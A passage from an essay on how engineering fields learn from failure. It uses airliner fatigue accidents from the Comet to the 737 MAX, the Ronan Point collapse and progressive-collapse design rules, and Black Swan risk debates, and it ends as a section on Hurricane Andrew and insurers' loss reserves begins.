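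A ship strike on the Key Bridge was a bigger event of a known kind, and engineers, unusually, had a usable estimate of its probability. In March 2025 the NTSB identified 68 other bridges that had not been assessed against recent ship traffic, and asked their 30 owners to assess them. By November, 13 owners had finished the calculation, and five of those had at least one bridge above the risk threshold. One of the five was the Maryland authority, whose consultant found that both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge exceeded it.

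## Jet airliners from the Comet to the 737 MAX: when learning from failure works

Airlines have much less freedom to ignore the lessons of past failures than the owners of old bridges, who did not have to act on what engineers had learned about ship strikes. When a crash or an inspection exposes a fault in one type of aircraft, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify every aircraft of that type. Learning from failure should therefore be especially likely to work in aviation.

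Flying has become much safer. In *Airline safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) put a passenger's risk of dying at 1 in 350,000 boardings for 1968 to 1977 and 1 in 13.7 million for 2018 to 2022, a 39-fold improvement. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, up from one in 2023. By the 1/√k rule, a rate estimated from seven events is uncertain by about 38%, so the one-year rise is weak evidence of a trend.

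The long decline has many causes, though. Engines became more reliable, pilots trained in simulators, and cockpits gained ground-proximity alarms. The totals don't separate these improvements from lessons learned in crashes. The history of metal fatigue is better evidence, because most rule changes responded to a particular failure, and later failures showed what each change had missed.

### The Comet and a test that misled its makers

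Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. An airliner's cabin goes through one such load on every flight, when it is pressurised and then depressurised. The de Havilland Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952, was the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin, and its makers knew they had little experience to rely on.

De Havilland compensated by making the Comet's cabin stronger than the rules required. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the rules called for a cabin that could withstand twice its working pressure and for a proof test at 1.33 times that working pressure. De Havilland designed for 2.5 times and tested to twice. In 1953, when regulators began to ask for more fatigue testing, its engineers repeatedly pressurised the same test cabin, which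 lasted 16,000 cycles. They expected a Comet to fly 10,000, so the margin looked comfortable.

On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. De Havilland modified the fleet to "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", including wing fatigue but not cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. A third had broken up near Calcutta the year before, but it was flying through a thunderstorm, which seemed to explain the accident and is still the official cause.

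Investigators then put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a water tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate further flights. They used water because it barely compresses, so a rupture would not blow the cabin apart as it would with air. After 1,830 cycles in the tank, the skin failed at the corner of a squarish window. Searchers later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft with fatigue damage at a similar corner.

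| Comet cabin | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|
| Test cabin, previously taken to twice working pressure | 16,000 |
| Aircraft in the water tank | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | 900 |

The strength test explains most of the gap. Doubling the pressure strained the metal at the window corners enough to make it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had gone through that test, so de Havilland's extra caution about bursting had made the test cabin unlike the aircraft it represented. The wreck near Naples lay too deep to recover much of it. Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the inquiry would say only that the cause was possibly the same.

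From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. The revised margin covered cabin fatigue in aircraft like the one tested. Engineers already knew about fatigue, but those who had set the earlier margin did not expect it to develop so quickly at the corner of a window in a pressurised cabin.

### Lusaka and the undetected crack

De Havilland had given the Comet a "safe life", a number of flights after which critical parts would need major repair or replacement. This approach depends on an accurate estimate of how long parts will last. Boeing and other manufacturers preferred "fail-safe" structures, in which the remaining parts can carry the flight loads if any one part breaks. Because of this redundancy, designers don't need to know when a part will break, but someone still has to notice when one does.

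On May 14, 1977, a Boeing 707-300 cargo aircraft operated by Dan-Air lost the right half of its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, on approach to Lusaka in Zambia. It dived into the ground, killing all six people on board. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the loss to a claim Boeing had carried over from an earlier model. On the first 707s, the stabiliser's main beam, called the rear spar, had two chords. These are long strips that carry most of the bending load, and Boeing had shown in tests that the structure survived if the upper one failed. The 707-300 had a larger stabiliser and a third chord for extra redundancy, and Boeing relied on analysis and the old tests.

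Then flight tests showed that the new stabiliser twisted too easily. Boeing replaced part of its aluminium skin with stainless steel, and the stiffer skin pushed more load through the fasteners into the spar. A crack started at the eleventh fastener hole, in a place Boeing had not analysed, and grew for about 7,200 flights. After the crash, engineers cut the upper chord of another 707-300 stabiliser and loaded it. The remaining structure broke at roughly the load that the Dan-Air aircraft had met on its approach, so it lacked the redundancy that the analysis had predicted.

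Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch (AIB) found that nobody had fatigue-tested the 707-300's stabiliser before certification. Existing inspections couldn't detect a partly cracked chord. They would probably have caught a fully broken one, but the remaining structure could not survive a normal landing approach once the chord broke, so inspectors had almost no time to find the break. Inspectors later found cracks in 38 of the 521 aircraft in service, about 7%.

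In December 1978 the FAA adopted a new approach, called damage tolerance, for new designs. Designers now had to evaluate how a damaged structure would behave and schedule inspections to find cracks before they became dangerous. The Lusaka crack shows how this is supposed to work. It took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed surface of the chord, and the FAA ordered an inspection of the surviving aircraft every 375 flights, which would give inspectors about nine chances to find a similar crack. If each inspection missed half of all cracks, and the misses were independent, all nine would fail about once in 500 cases. The assumption of independence is the weak part of this estimate, because if the inspection method cannot detect the crack, every inspection will miss it.

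### Aloha and many small cracks

The Boeing 737 was older than the damage-tolerance rule, so it got a supplementary inspection programme, due by November 1985. The programme left out the cabin's thin skin because damage there was expected to be obvious without inspection. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with reinforcing "tear straps". A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn and open a flap of skin, letting air escape and alerting the crew.

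Boeing had evidence for this. Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that Boeing's engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the planned life, without producing a major crack.

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 that had made 89,680 flights lost 18 feet of its upper cabin at 24,000 feet. The wind swept a flight attendant out of the cabin, and the pilots landed the damaged aircraft. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the failure began in the joints where skin panels overlap. Glue was meant to carry the pressure load across these joints, but on early 737s it often bonded badly. The load passed to the rivets, and cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes at once. These joined into a single crack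 that the fuselage's reinforcing straps couldn't stop.

Why this defeats inspection is easiest to see with a rough model. Suppose a crack's growth per flight is proportional to the square of its length L, a fair approximation for many metals under steady loads:

dL/dN = cL²,

where N is the number of flights and c a constant. Growing from L₁ to L₂ then takes (1/c)(1/L₁ − 1/L₂) flights. Say that inspectors can see a crack once it reaches 10 millimetres. If a lone crack becomes dangerous at 1,000 millimetres, close to the 40-inch limit, they have 0.099/c flights to find it. If the cracks at neighbouring holes meet when each is 12 millimetres long, they have 0.017/c, about a sixth as many. If inspectors can see only cracks longer than 12 millimetres, they have none. The model is generous, because neighbouring cracks also speed up each other's growth.

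In 1970, airlines reported corrosion in the type of joint that later failed on Aloha's 737, and Boeing changed the design in 1972. By 1987, airlines had found fatigue cracks in several joints, and Boeing recommended inspecting all of them. The FAA made inspection compulsory only for the upper pair, known as S-4 left and right. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had relied on statistics showing that S-4 was more likely to crack, and had also considered how much work the inspections would take. The joint that failed was S-10 left. The FAA had set its safety margin from past failures by requiring inspections only where most of the cracks had been found.

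The damage-tolerance rules were supposed to remedy the weaknesses of fail-safe design, but the new inspections left out the skin because people trusted its fail-safe straps.

### Flying only as far as the evidence goes

The Los Angeles Times' *FAA Order Curbs Use of Older 737s* reported that two days after the accident, the FAA barred 737s with more than 55,000 landings from flying above 23,000 feet until airlines had inspected them. Flying lower reduces the pressure difference across the skin.

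The permanent rules took much longer. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) required manufacturers of new types to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the planned life. Damage is widespread when so many cracks are present at once that the structure can no longer carry its required load. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) covered repairs, because a new aircraft's test specimen contains no bad ones. A faulty repair to a Japan Airlines 747 had led to 520 deaths in 1985, and a China Airlines 747 broke up in 2002 after cracks spread from scratches beneath a 22-year-old repair.

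The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) requires manufacturers of large airliners to set a "limit of validity", the number of flights or flying hours for which tests and analysis support the maintenance programme. An airline may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless someone produces evidence to justify extending it. The FAA reasoned that engineers understand a structure's fatigue only as far as they have tested and analysed it, and that widespread fatigue damage is certain if an aircraft flies for long enough. The rule therefore doesn't depend on predicting where the next crack will start.

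Airlines objected that widespread fatigue had directly caused no catastrophic accident since Aloha. This was a reasonable point about passenger jets, leaving aside the badly repaired China Airlines 747, but the FAA had a long list of near misses. Since 1988 it had issued about 100 directives on the problem, a quarter of them too urgent for advance public comment. Workers had found many of the cracks by luck, for instance while stripping paint. Wing failures had also destroyed three old firefighting aircraft and killed eight people.

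The FAA estimated the rule's benefits at only $4.8 million and its costs at $3.6 million in present value, and expected it to retire one aircraft in 20 years. The estimated benefits came from fewer emergency orders, not from prevented crashes. Some manufacturers planned to set their limits 33% to 180% above the original design goals, so the margin depends heavily on how good the supporting tests are.

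The rules did not end fatigue failures. In 2011 a Southwest Airlines 737 lost a flap of skin about five feet long at 34,000 feet, after cracks had spread from rivet holes drilled badly during manufacture. The aircraft landed and nobody died. Over the whole series of accidents, failures became less deadly, at least when nobody had botched a repair, and the remaining surprises came from features that the last test specimen lacked.

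### Why airliners became reliable

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, uses the Aloha accident to define an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a technical assumption proves false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. He argues that every test simplifies the world, and that engineers use the theory they are testing to decide what to leave out. Boeing tested a fuselage that was new, dry and properly glued, whereas Aloha's was 19 years old and had been exposed to salt air throughout its service.

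Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for disasters in which several trivial faults combine, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, and engineers learn little about valves or warning lights from it. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until somebody finds the false assumption, because every aircraft of the type was built on it, as happened with the Comets lost near Elba and Naples. Such accidents are more common in innovative designs, and investigating them is very useful. In Taleb's terms, they are Black Swans for the engineers who set the margin, caused by a mechanism nobody had seen or by a known one that behaves unexpectedly.

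Regulators want each critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flying hours. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that one copy of a system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show this. Engineers instead reach such figures by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But no test can establish to that precision that the parts are independent. This reasoning suggests that the calculations should be worthless, so it is puzzling that airliners crash about as rarely as the calculations predict.

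Downer's explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024) is that the industry does not really depend on those calculations. Thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly for many hours a day, which exposes rare faults, and investigators go to great lengths to find the causes. Manufacturers change their designs slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant, and they let the military try new materials first. A regulator certifying a new airliner mostly judges how much it differs from older ones with a known record. Downer thinks nuclear reactors are too few and varied to become reliable this way, and advanced AI, with its short record and fast-changing designs, doesn't obviously meet the conditions either.

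Downer's test case is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with new wings, alloys and pressurisation. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. With only one crash, the 95% interval for its underlying rate is wide, from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. But an aircraft with a true rate of 1 in a million would have had only a 5% chance of any crash in so few flights. The evidence therefore favours Downer, though it can't show that Concorde's novelty explains its crash rate.

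### Objections to Downer

Aloha is a poor example of an unforeseeable accident. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and faulted the FAA for not requiring inspection of every joint. A passenger noticed a crack in the skin as she boarded. Inspectors could have found the cracks at S-10 by following Boeing's existing advice and doing the work properly, without a better theory of how cracks join.

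Downer expects this objection. He replies that Aloha only illustrates his category, which follows from the uncertainty of even the best engineering knowledge. He also doubts that the airline was unusually careless, and the FAA did later receive reports of cracks throughout the 737 fleet. But his defence makes it hard to say which accidents belong in the category, and he admits that he has no simple rule for deciding. The Comet fits his definition better than Aloha does. The failure of Aloha's tear straps probably belongs in the category, but the accident as a whole does not, because it was preventable without knowing that the straps would fail.

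Downer may also give tests too little credit. Cracks on an Airbus A300 test specimen, and later on aircraft in service, led investigators to a danger in neighbouring fuselage frames in 2002. Analysis and fatigue tests led Boeing to issue instructions on the 747's rear pressure bulkhead in 2005. Both cases appear in the FAA's list of discoveries since Aloha. By then engineers knew what to look for, which Downer would credit to service experience, but the tests still revealed problems before any crash.

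"Slow design change" is also loose enough to fit almost any success. Many engineers considered composite airframes radical, but Downer counts them as cautious because military aircraft had used composites for decades. The Boeing 787 has a largely composite fuselage, yet its early trouble came from lithium batteries. One caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston in 2013, and the engineer Squair (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, suggested calling the fire an epistemic accident. Unless we can tell in advance which design changes are too large, the theory is more useful for explaining the past record than for guiding designers.

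The service record is also less conclusive than Downer implies. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 82 years to log that many. Experience can therefore confirm that airliners seldom crash, but not that each system on board meets its required failure rate.

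### General lessons and specific ones

Downer holds that the lessons of crashes are mostly specific, such as how one alloy behaves around one kind of rivet. Studies of organisations suggest that some learning is broader. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) analysed accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had varied causes later had fewer accidents than those whose mishaps were alike. Haunschild and Sullivan explain this by saying that varied causes force a deeper search, whereas an airline that keeps seeing the same kind of error settles for blaming the pilot. The effect appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology.

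Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared the effects of past successes and failures on organisations that launch rockets into orbit. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much an organisation learned, which is a problem for any industry that hopes to learn safely from small mishaps alone.

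Neither study was an experiment, and an organisation often does better after a run of bad luck without having learned anything. Both studies also measure overall failure rates, so they can't show whether a lesson about one mechanism helped prevent failures by another. Most likely, habits of investigation carry over between problems but most technical findings don't.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, half a century after the first 737 flew, and few new airliners have inherited a longer record. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but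 MCAS used only one at a time.

False readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not keep the nose up, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat a false activation like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within seconds. It had also left MCAS out of their manuals and, during development, had increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

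The MAX crashes were not epistemic accidents. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) records that a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing's mistake was closer to the one behind the Lusaka crash, when it assumed that evidence from an earlier model covered a stabiliser that now behaved differently. The British investigators of that crash had warned against certifying modified designs on old data, but engineers retained only the specific lesson about fatigue in tail spars.

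Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology changes how accidents arise, and MCAS fits her argument. Only the sensor had to break. The software did what its designers had specified, so decades of data on worn or broken 737 parts had little bearing on it.

Feedback from the Indonesian crash came too slowly to prevent the Ethiopian one 132 days later. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second, regulators grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and required MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each event.

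In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Engineers had understood the danger of missing bolts for generations. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, called the accident an anomaly with ominous implications, since a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error hardly ever endangers a modern airliner.

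## Ronan Point, 1968: designing buildings for damage from any cause

Most aviation rules deal with a particular fault, such as fatigue around a rivet hole. After one corner of Ronan Point, a London tower block, collapsed in 1968, British regulators adopted a more general rule, which required buildings of five or more storeys to survive the loss of a column or a section of wall, whatever the cause. Few engineering rules come closer to what Taleb recommends, and it predates his book by 37 years.

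### How a small explosion brought down a corner of the tower

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in Newham, east London. It was built of stacked precast concrete panels without a supporting frame, so the walls held up the floors. According to London Museum's *Built to fail*, the block was barely two months old on May 16, 1968. Gas had leaked from the cooker connection in the 18th-floor kitchen of a tenant, Ivy Hodge, and early that morning she struck a match there.

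According to the official inquiry, quoted in Somes (1973), *Abnormal Loading on Buildings and Progressive Collapse*, the explosion blew out the end wall of Hodge's living room and bedroom, which supported the corner of the floor above. That corner fell, then the walls and floors above it, and the falling concrete broke through the floors below down to the base of the tower. The collapse killed four people and injured 17, though London Museum counts five deaths. It could easily have killed more, but below the 16th floor only living rooms fell, while most tenants were in their bedrooms, and three of the four flats directly above Hodge's were empty.

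Hodge survived, although she was within a few feet of the explosion. *Progressive Collapse Basics* (Nair, 2004) estimates that the part of the building that collapsed was about 20 times as large as the part the explosion directly damaged. Engineers call this a disproportionate collapse.

The explosion itself was no Black Swan. From fire brigade reports for 1966, the inquiry estimated that explosions of manufactured gas caused structural damage each year in 3.5 of every million homes supplied with it. For a block of 110 flats with a life of 60 years, that gives

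3.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 110 × 60 = 0.023,

or roughly one block in 50. The surprise was how far the damage spread. The inquiry found that most structural engineers working on tall blocks of this kind had not considered progressive collapse, in which one failure sets off the next, as Building's *What went wrong and why* reports. It also thought that many other blocks were probably vulnerable. The trigger was therefore a known hazard with a known frequency, but most designers had left the failure mechanism out of their models.

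Banning gas from towers might have been cheaper than strengthening them, and France already banned it in buildings taller than 50 metres. The inquiry rejected this argument. A ban would have removed only one cause of damage, and Somes, writing in 1973, listed many others, including bombs, lorries, cranes, aircraft, floods that wash away foundations, and design mistakes. He concluded from earlier surveys that only a small minority of building failures come from types of load that the designer explicitly considered. He added, in an argument close to Taleb's, that no list of the other loads could be complete, partly because new technology keeps creating more of them.

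### Three ways to limit a collapse

Vrouwenvelder describes a collapse as a sequence in which some event damages part of a building and the damage then spreads. For any one kind of event, the chance of collapse is

P(event) × P(local damage, given the event) × P(collapse, given the damage).

Robustness rules aim to reduce the chance that local damage leads to collapse. A designer can study that chance by assuming the damage has already happened, without estimating how often gas, lorries or bombs will cause it. Suppose an unforeseen mechanism has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a column however strong it is, so a larger safety factor would not help. If the building would survive the loss of that column nine times out of ten, the chance of collapse falls to 1 in 10,000.

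In its 2011 report for the government, *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse*, the engineering firm Arup traced the British rules back to a ministry circular of November 1968 and a 1970 amendment to the Building Regulations. By 1992, official guidance listed three methods in order of preference.

The first is to tie the structure together with continuous steel through the floors, walls and columns, so that a floor that loses a support can hang from its neighbours. The Institution of Structural Engineers proposed in 1971 that the horizontal ties in framed buildings should withstand a pull of 25 kilonewtons, about the weight of 2.5 tonnes, for each metre of floor width, and more for long spans or heavy floors. Under the 1992 guidance, a designer who provided effective horizontal and vertical ties would probably not have to do anything more.

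Where full tying is impossible, the designer checks that the building could bridge the gap left by removing any one untied column or section of wall, even if what remains is badly damaged. If some floor would still fall, the collapse must not spread beyond the adjacent storeys or cover more than 70 square metres or 15% of a storey, whichever is less. This stress test specifies the damage but not the cause, so it avoids part of Taleb's objection to stress tests, though someone still has to decide how much damage to assume.

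If removing a column or wall would bring down too much of the building, the designer must strengthen it as a "key element". It must withstand a pressure of 34 kilopascals (5 pounds per square inch) from any direction while carrying its usual load. That pressure is equivalent to the weight of about 3.5 tonnes on every square metre.

### What the rules kept from the last failure

The 5 psi pressure comes from the ministry's 1968 circular, which covered only flats built from precast concrete panels and appeared six months after one such block collapsed. A steady pressure suits a gas explosion. Somes explains that the pressure from burning gas lasts several hundred milliseconds, while a wall or floor takes only 20 to 40 milliseconds to vibrate once, so the load on it is close to a steady push. One kilogram of TNT a metre away requires a different calculation because it produces about 160 psi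 for less than a millisecond.

Even gas explosions can exceed 5 psi. When gas collected in basements under a row of shops in Clarkston, Glasgow, the explosion reached an estimated 7.3 psi and possibly twice that. Exceeding the design pressure is especially serious for a key element. Arup calls this kind of design a cliff edge, because once the element fails, the building suffers the collapse that its designer had judged intolerable. Strengthening key elements is therefore the part of the rules most open to Taleb's criticism.

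The other two methods depend less on the cause of damage, but they assume buildings like those of the 1960s. Arup found that columns once typically stood on a grid of 6 by 6 metres, whereas grids of 12 by 13.5 metres had become common. An interior column supports about 36 square metres of each floor on the old grid, well within the 70-square-metre limit, but 162 square metres on the new one. Builders have also largely stopped using masonry partitions and infill walls. Arup concluded that such changes had "indisputably diminished" the robustness of buildings, while the rules had hardly changed in 40 years. The Institution of Structural Engineers has since updated its advice, and its *Structural robustness and disproportionate collapse in buildings* now covers existing buildings, collapses caused by fire, and light steel frames.

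Many older blocks remain in use. Inside Housing's *The LPS files* reports that an estimated 350 large-panel buildings in England still have mains gas.

### Oklahoma City and the World Trade Center

Nair, a structural engineer in Chicago, asked whether each method would have limited three well-known collapses. He thinks stronger panels at Ronan Point would still have blown out and spare load paths would have been hard to add, but better connections between walls and floors would probably have made the collapse much smaller.

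The Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City is a harder case. On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb destroyed or badly damaged three columns at the building's base. These columns supported a transfer girder, a large beam that carried the more closely spaced columns above. When the girder failed, much of the building fell.

A rule requiring the building to survive the loss of any one column would almost certainly have eliminated that girder. The designers would have continued the smaller columns down to the ground, 20 feet apart instead of 40. But Nair estimates that the bomb would then have destroyed at least five of them, and the collapse would have been about as large. Losing five columns to one bomb would have been a common-cause failure. He thinks better connections and the kind of reinforcement used in earthquake zones could have made the disaster much smaller by confining the collapse to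 a strip 60 to 80 feet wide.

Nair also points out that a one-column rule treats every column as equally easy to destroy. Designing a building to survive the loss of a small column costs less, so the rule may encourage designers to use many weak columns, which makes a building more vulnerable to bombs.

American regulators have had trouble deciding how general the rule should be. In 2000 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, required them to survive the loss of any one beam, slab or column. In 2003 it limited the structural requirements to buildings at risk of a blast. Separate guidelines issued the same year again required most larger buildings to survive the loss of one column, whatever the threat.

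Nair finds no method that would have helped the World Trade Center. The outer frames of the towers already had so many closely connected columns that more redundancy was hard to imagine, and the aircraft and fires did too much damage for spare interior columns to matter. He doesn't count these collapses as disproportionate, because the cause was also enormous. He concludes that the codes of 2004 would not reliably have prevented even the collapse at Ronan Point.

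These are one engineer's judgements about buildings that nobody can test again, but there is some evidence that the general approach works. In 1972 a bomb containing 280 pounds of gelignite blew away the walls of half an army building at Aldershot in England, but its concrete frame stayed up. Somes also describes three experiments in which researchers removed part of a main ground-floor wall from a five-storey brick structure, which remained stable each time.

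### When ties pull a building down

Strong connections can also spread a collapse, because a large falling section can drag down parts of the building that would otherwise have stood. A team at the Polytechnic University of Valencia analysed 40 real collapses and ran simulations to learn when this happens. CORDIS's *Fuse-based segmentation design*, a report on the project for its European Union funders, gives large initial failures and wide spaces between columns as two examples of such conditions.

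The team's solution resembles an electrical fuse. Some connections must hold after a small failure and break after a large one. If S is the force on such a connection after a small failure and D is the force that would drag down the neighbouring section, the strength R must satisfy

S < R < D.

A connection weaker than S would let the building break apart when it could have been saved, and one stronger than D would spread the collapse it was meant to stop.

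Nirvan Makoond, Andri Setiawan, Manuel Buitrago and Jose Adam published a full-scale test of the idea in *Nature* in 2024. Their two-storey precast concrete building measured 15 by 12 metres, according to Archinect's *Lizard tails are effective at producing building collapse prevention strategies*. Building Resilient's *Partial collapse test of a precast concrete structure*, the research group's own account, says the team loaded it with more than 8,000 sandbags weighing 216 tons in total. On June 23, 2023, they slowly removed two columns at the edge, and the building stood. Then they suddenly removed the corner column. Part of the building collapsed and broke away, and the rest stayed standing.

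The test shows that a collapse can stop at a planned boundary. It is weaker evidence that the whole building would have fallen with ordinary connections, because the team had no matching building for comparison. Building Resilient also attributed the result partly to a "natural" tendency of precast construction to split into segments, so it is unclear how much the special design added. *Buildings that include weak points on purpose withstand more damage*, a statement from the university's research institute, ICITECH, says the method would add little or nothing to the cost of a structure.

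In April 2026 the group announced a second full-scale test, of a steel building. Building Resilient's *ENDURE Project Achieves Major Milestone with Full-Scale Partial Collapse Test* reports that nearly half of the building survived the sudden loss of three columns. The result matters because steel frames don't have the joints between precast parts that may have helped in the first test.

The group did include a comparison in another experiment, on strengthening old buildings. The researchers built a concrete building without modern robustness measures and fixed stiff steel beams to its roof, so the floors could hang from the top if a lower column failed. When they removed an important ground-floor column, the building suffered only minor damage. They then repaired it, took off the roof beams and removed the same column again on July 20, 2026, and the whole building collapsed, according to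 AlphaGalileo's *The UPV has designed an innovative reinforcement system*. The repair may have left some weakness, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Fuse-like connections are a structural version of Taleb's advice to limit how much any single failure can destroy. The designer doesn't have to forecast what will start the collapse, but does have to decide where the boundaries go and how large a failure must be before the connections break and let part of the building fall.

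### Managing consequences without estimating likelihood

Some engineers accept Taleb's critique outright. Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences. Avinash Nafday, a civil engineer at the California State Lands Commission, argues in *Strategies for Managing the Consequences of Black Swan Events* (2009) that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a Black Swan, so engineers should work on the consequences alone. Ronan Point is one of his examples.

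His strategies range from choosing a safer site to insurance and emergency response. Several work whatever causes the damage. Valves that divide an oil pipeline into sections limit a spill whether an earthquake or a ship breaks the pipe. If a pipeline runs along a weak wharf, the owner can move it to a separate support and prevent a spill without paying to rebuild the wharf. Under the operating manual at Port Blair in the Andaman Islands, ships were to leave as soon as anyone felt strong shaking. After the earthquake of December 2004, the port cut the mooring lines of 20 vessels without knowing that a tsunami was coming. The first wave arrived 50 minutes later, and nobody there died.

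Other items on Nafday's list depend on knowing the hazard. Hurricane forecasts help only against hurricanes, and choosing a site safe from floods requires knowing which areas flood. One of his examples of missing evidence is also wrong. He writes that no known hurricane has hit the coast of Georgia, but the Sea Islands hurricane of 1893 came ashore near Savannah. That mistake fits Vrouwenvelder's view that completely unknown hazards are very rare, and that forgotten, neglected or underestimated ones matter more.

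Nafday also says that nobody could have estimated the probability of the Oklahoma City bombing. He is probably right about that building, but there were records of bombings in general. Somes used FBI figures showing 608 explosive bombings in the United States in the first ten months of 1972. He estimated that at least 702 gas explosions, bombings and similar events a year struck American homes severely enough to threaten a collapse. If each collapse of a vulnerable 100-home block killed 25 people, its residents would face a greater risk from collapse than from fire. With four deaths, as at Ronan Point, the risk from collapse would be about a quarter of the risk from fire. The estimate is rough, but a regulator can see from it that the problem deserves attention.

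It is hard to decide how much to spend on protection without estimating how likely the damage is. British safety law requires people to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a test that the Court of Appeal set out in 1949. Applying the test requires at least a rough idea of how often the protection will be needed.

### Overreaction after September 11

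John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, worry about the opposite mistake. In *The curse of the Black Swan* (2016), they distinguish a harbinger, which shows that similar events are more likely than people thought, from an aberration, which doesn't. They argue that people tend to treat a shocking event as a harbinger even though outliers are more likely to be aberrations. This can lead to expensive protection that nobody dares to cut, because any cut appears to make people less safe.

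Mueller and Stewart also accuse Taleb of selection bias, because he defines Black Swans by their extreme impact and so leaves out surprises that had little effect. In 1985 a bomb on an Air India flight from Canada killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as large as that of the United States on September 11, 2001. Canada tightened airport security and opened an investigation but did not go to war. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the lasting impact of such events comes mainly from the reaction to them.

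After September 11, American intelligence agencies expected a second, worse wave of attacks, which did not come. At the end of 2001, about 40% of Americans worried that terrorists would harm them or a family member, and that share had barely changed by the time Mueller and Stewart wrote. An American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack, counting September 11, was about one in four million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards an individual risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

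Taleb's arguments about fat tails weaken this evidence. In a country of 300 million people, a yearly risk of one in four million means 75 deaths a year. That estimate depends almost entirely on September 11, when nearly 3,000 people died, as many as in 40 average years. Fifteen years without a repeat is also a short record, compatible at the 95% level with a yearly chance of a repeat as high as 18%. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, it would be one in 400,000, still well below the one in 10,000 that the British regulator considers unacceptable. But individual risk is an incomplete measure for disasters, and the regulator has a separate limit for single accidents that kill 50 people or more.

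Mueller and Stewart's argument is more convincing for the wars and security measures that followed September 11 than it would be for building rules, which their article doesn't examine. The Ronan Point inquiry had good reasons to treat the collapse as a harbinger, because gas explosions were happening at a measurable rate and other blocks probably had the same weakness. The remedy could also be cheap. Nair reports that in studies of recent building collapses, better connections could have prevented or reduced the damage at little extra cost.

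## Hurricane Andrew, 1992: how insurers reserve for losses beyond their records

An insurer's safety margin is the capital it holds to pay claims. Like strong connections in a building, capital helps whatever the cause of the damage, but the insurer still has to decide how much to hold. In the early 1990s, many American home insurers estimated hurricane costs from about thirty years of claims. On August 24, 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami and cost them nearly four times as much as any earlier hurricane.

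### Thirty years of claims

An actuary pricing home insurance in a hurricane state has to spread the cost of a rare storm over many quiet years. *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads* (Bradshaw and Homan, 1992) describes the most widely used procedure, which came from the Insurance Services Office, the industry's data pool. The actuary divides each year's wind losses by all other losses and finds the median of these ratios. A year counts as exceptional if its ratio is above both 0.25 and one and a half times the median. The actuary takes the part of each exceptional year's ratio that is above the median and averages these excesses over all the years on record.

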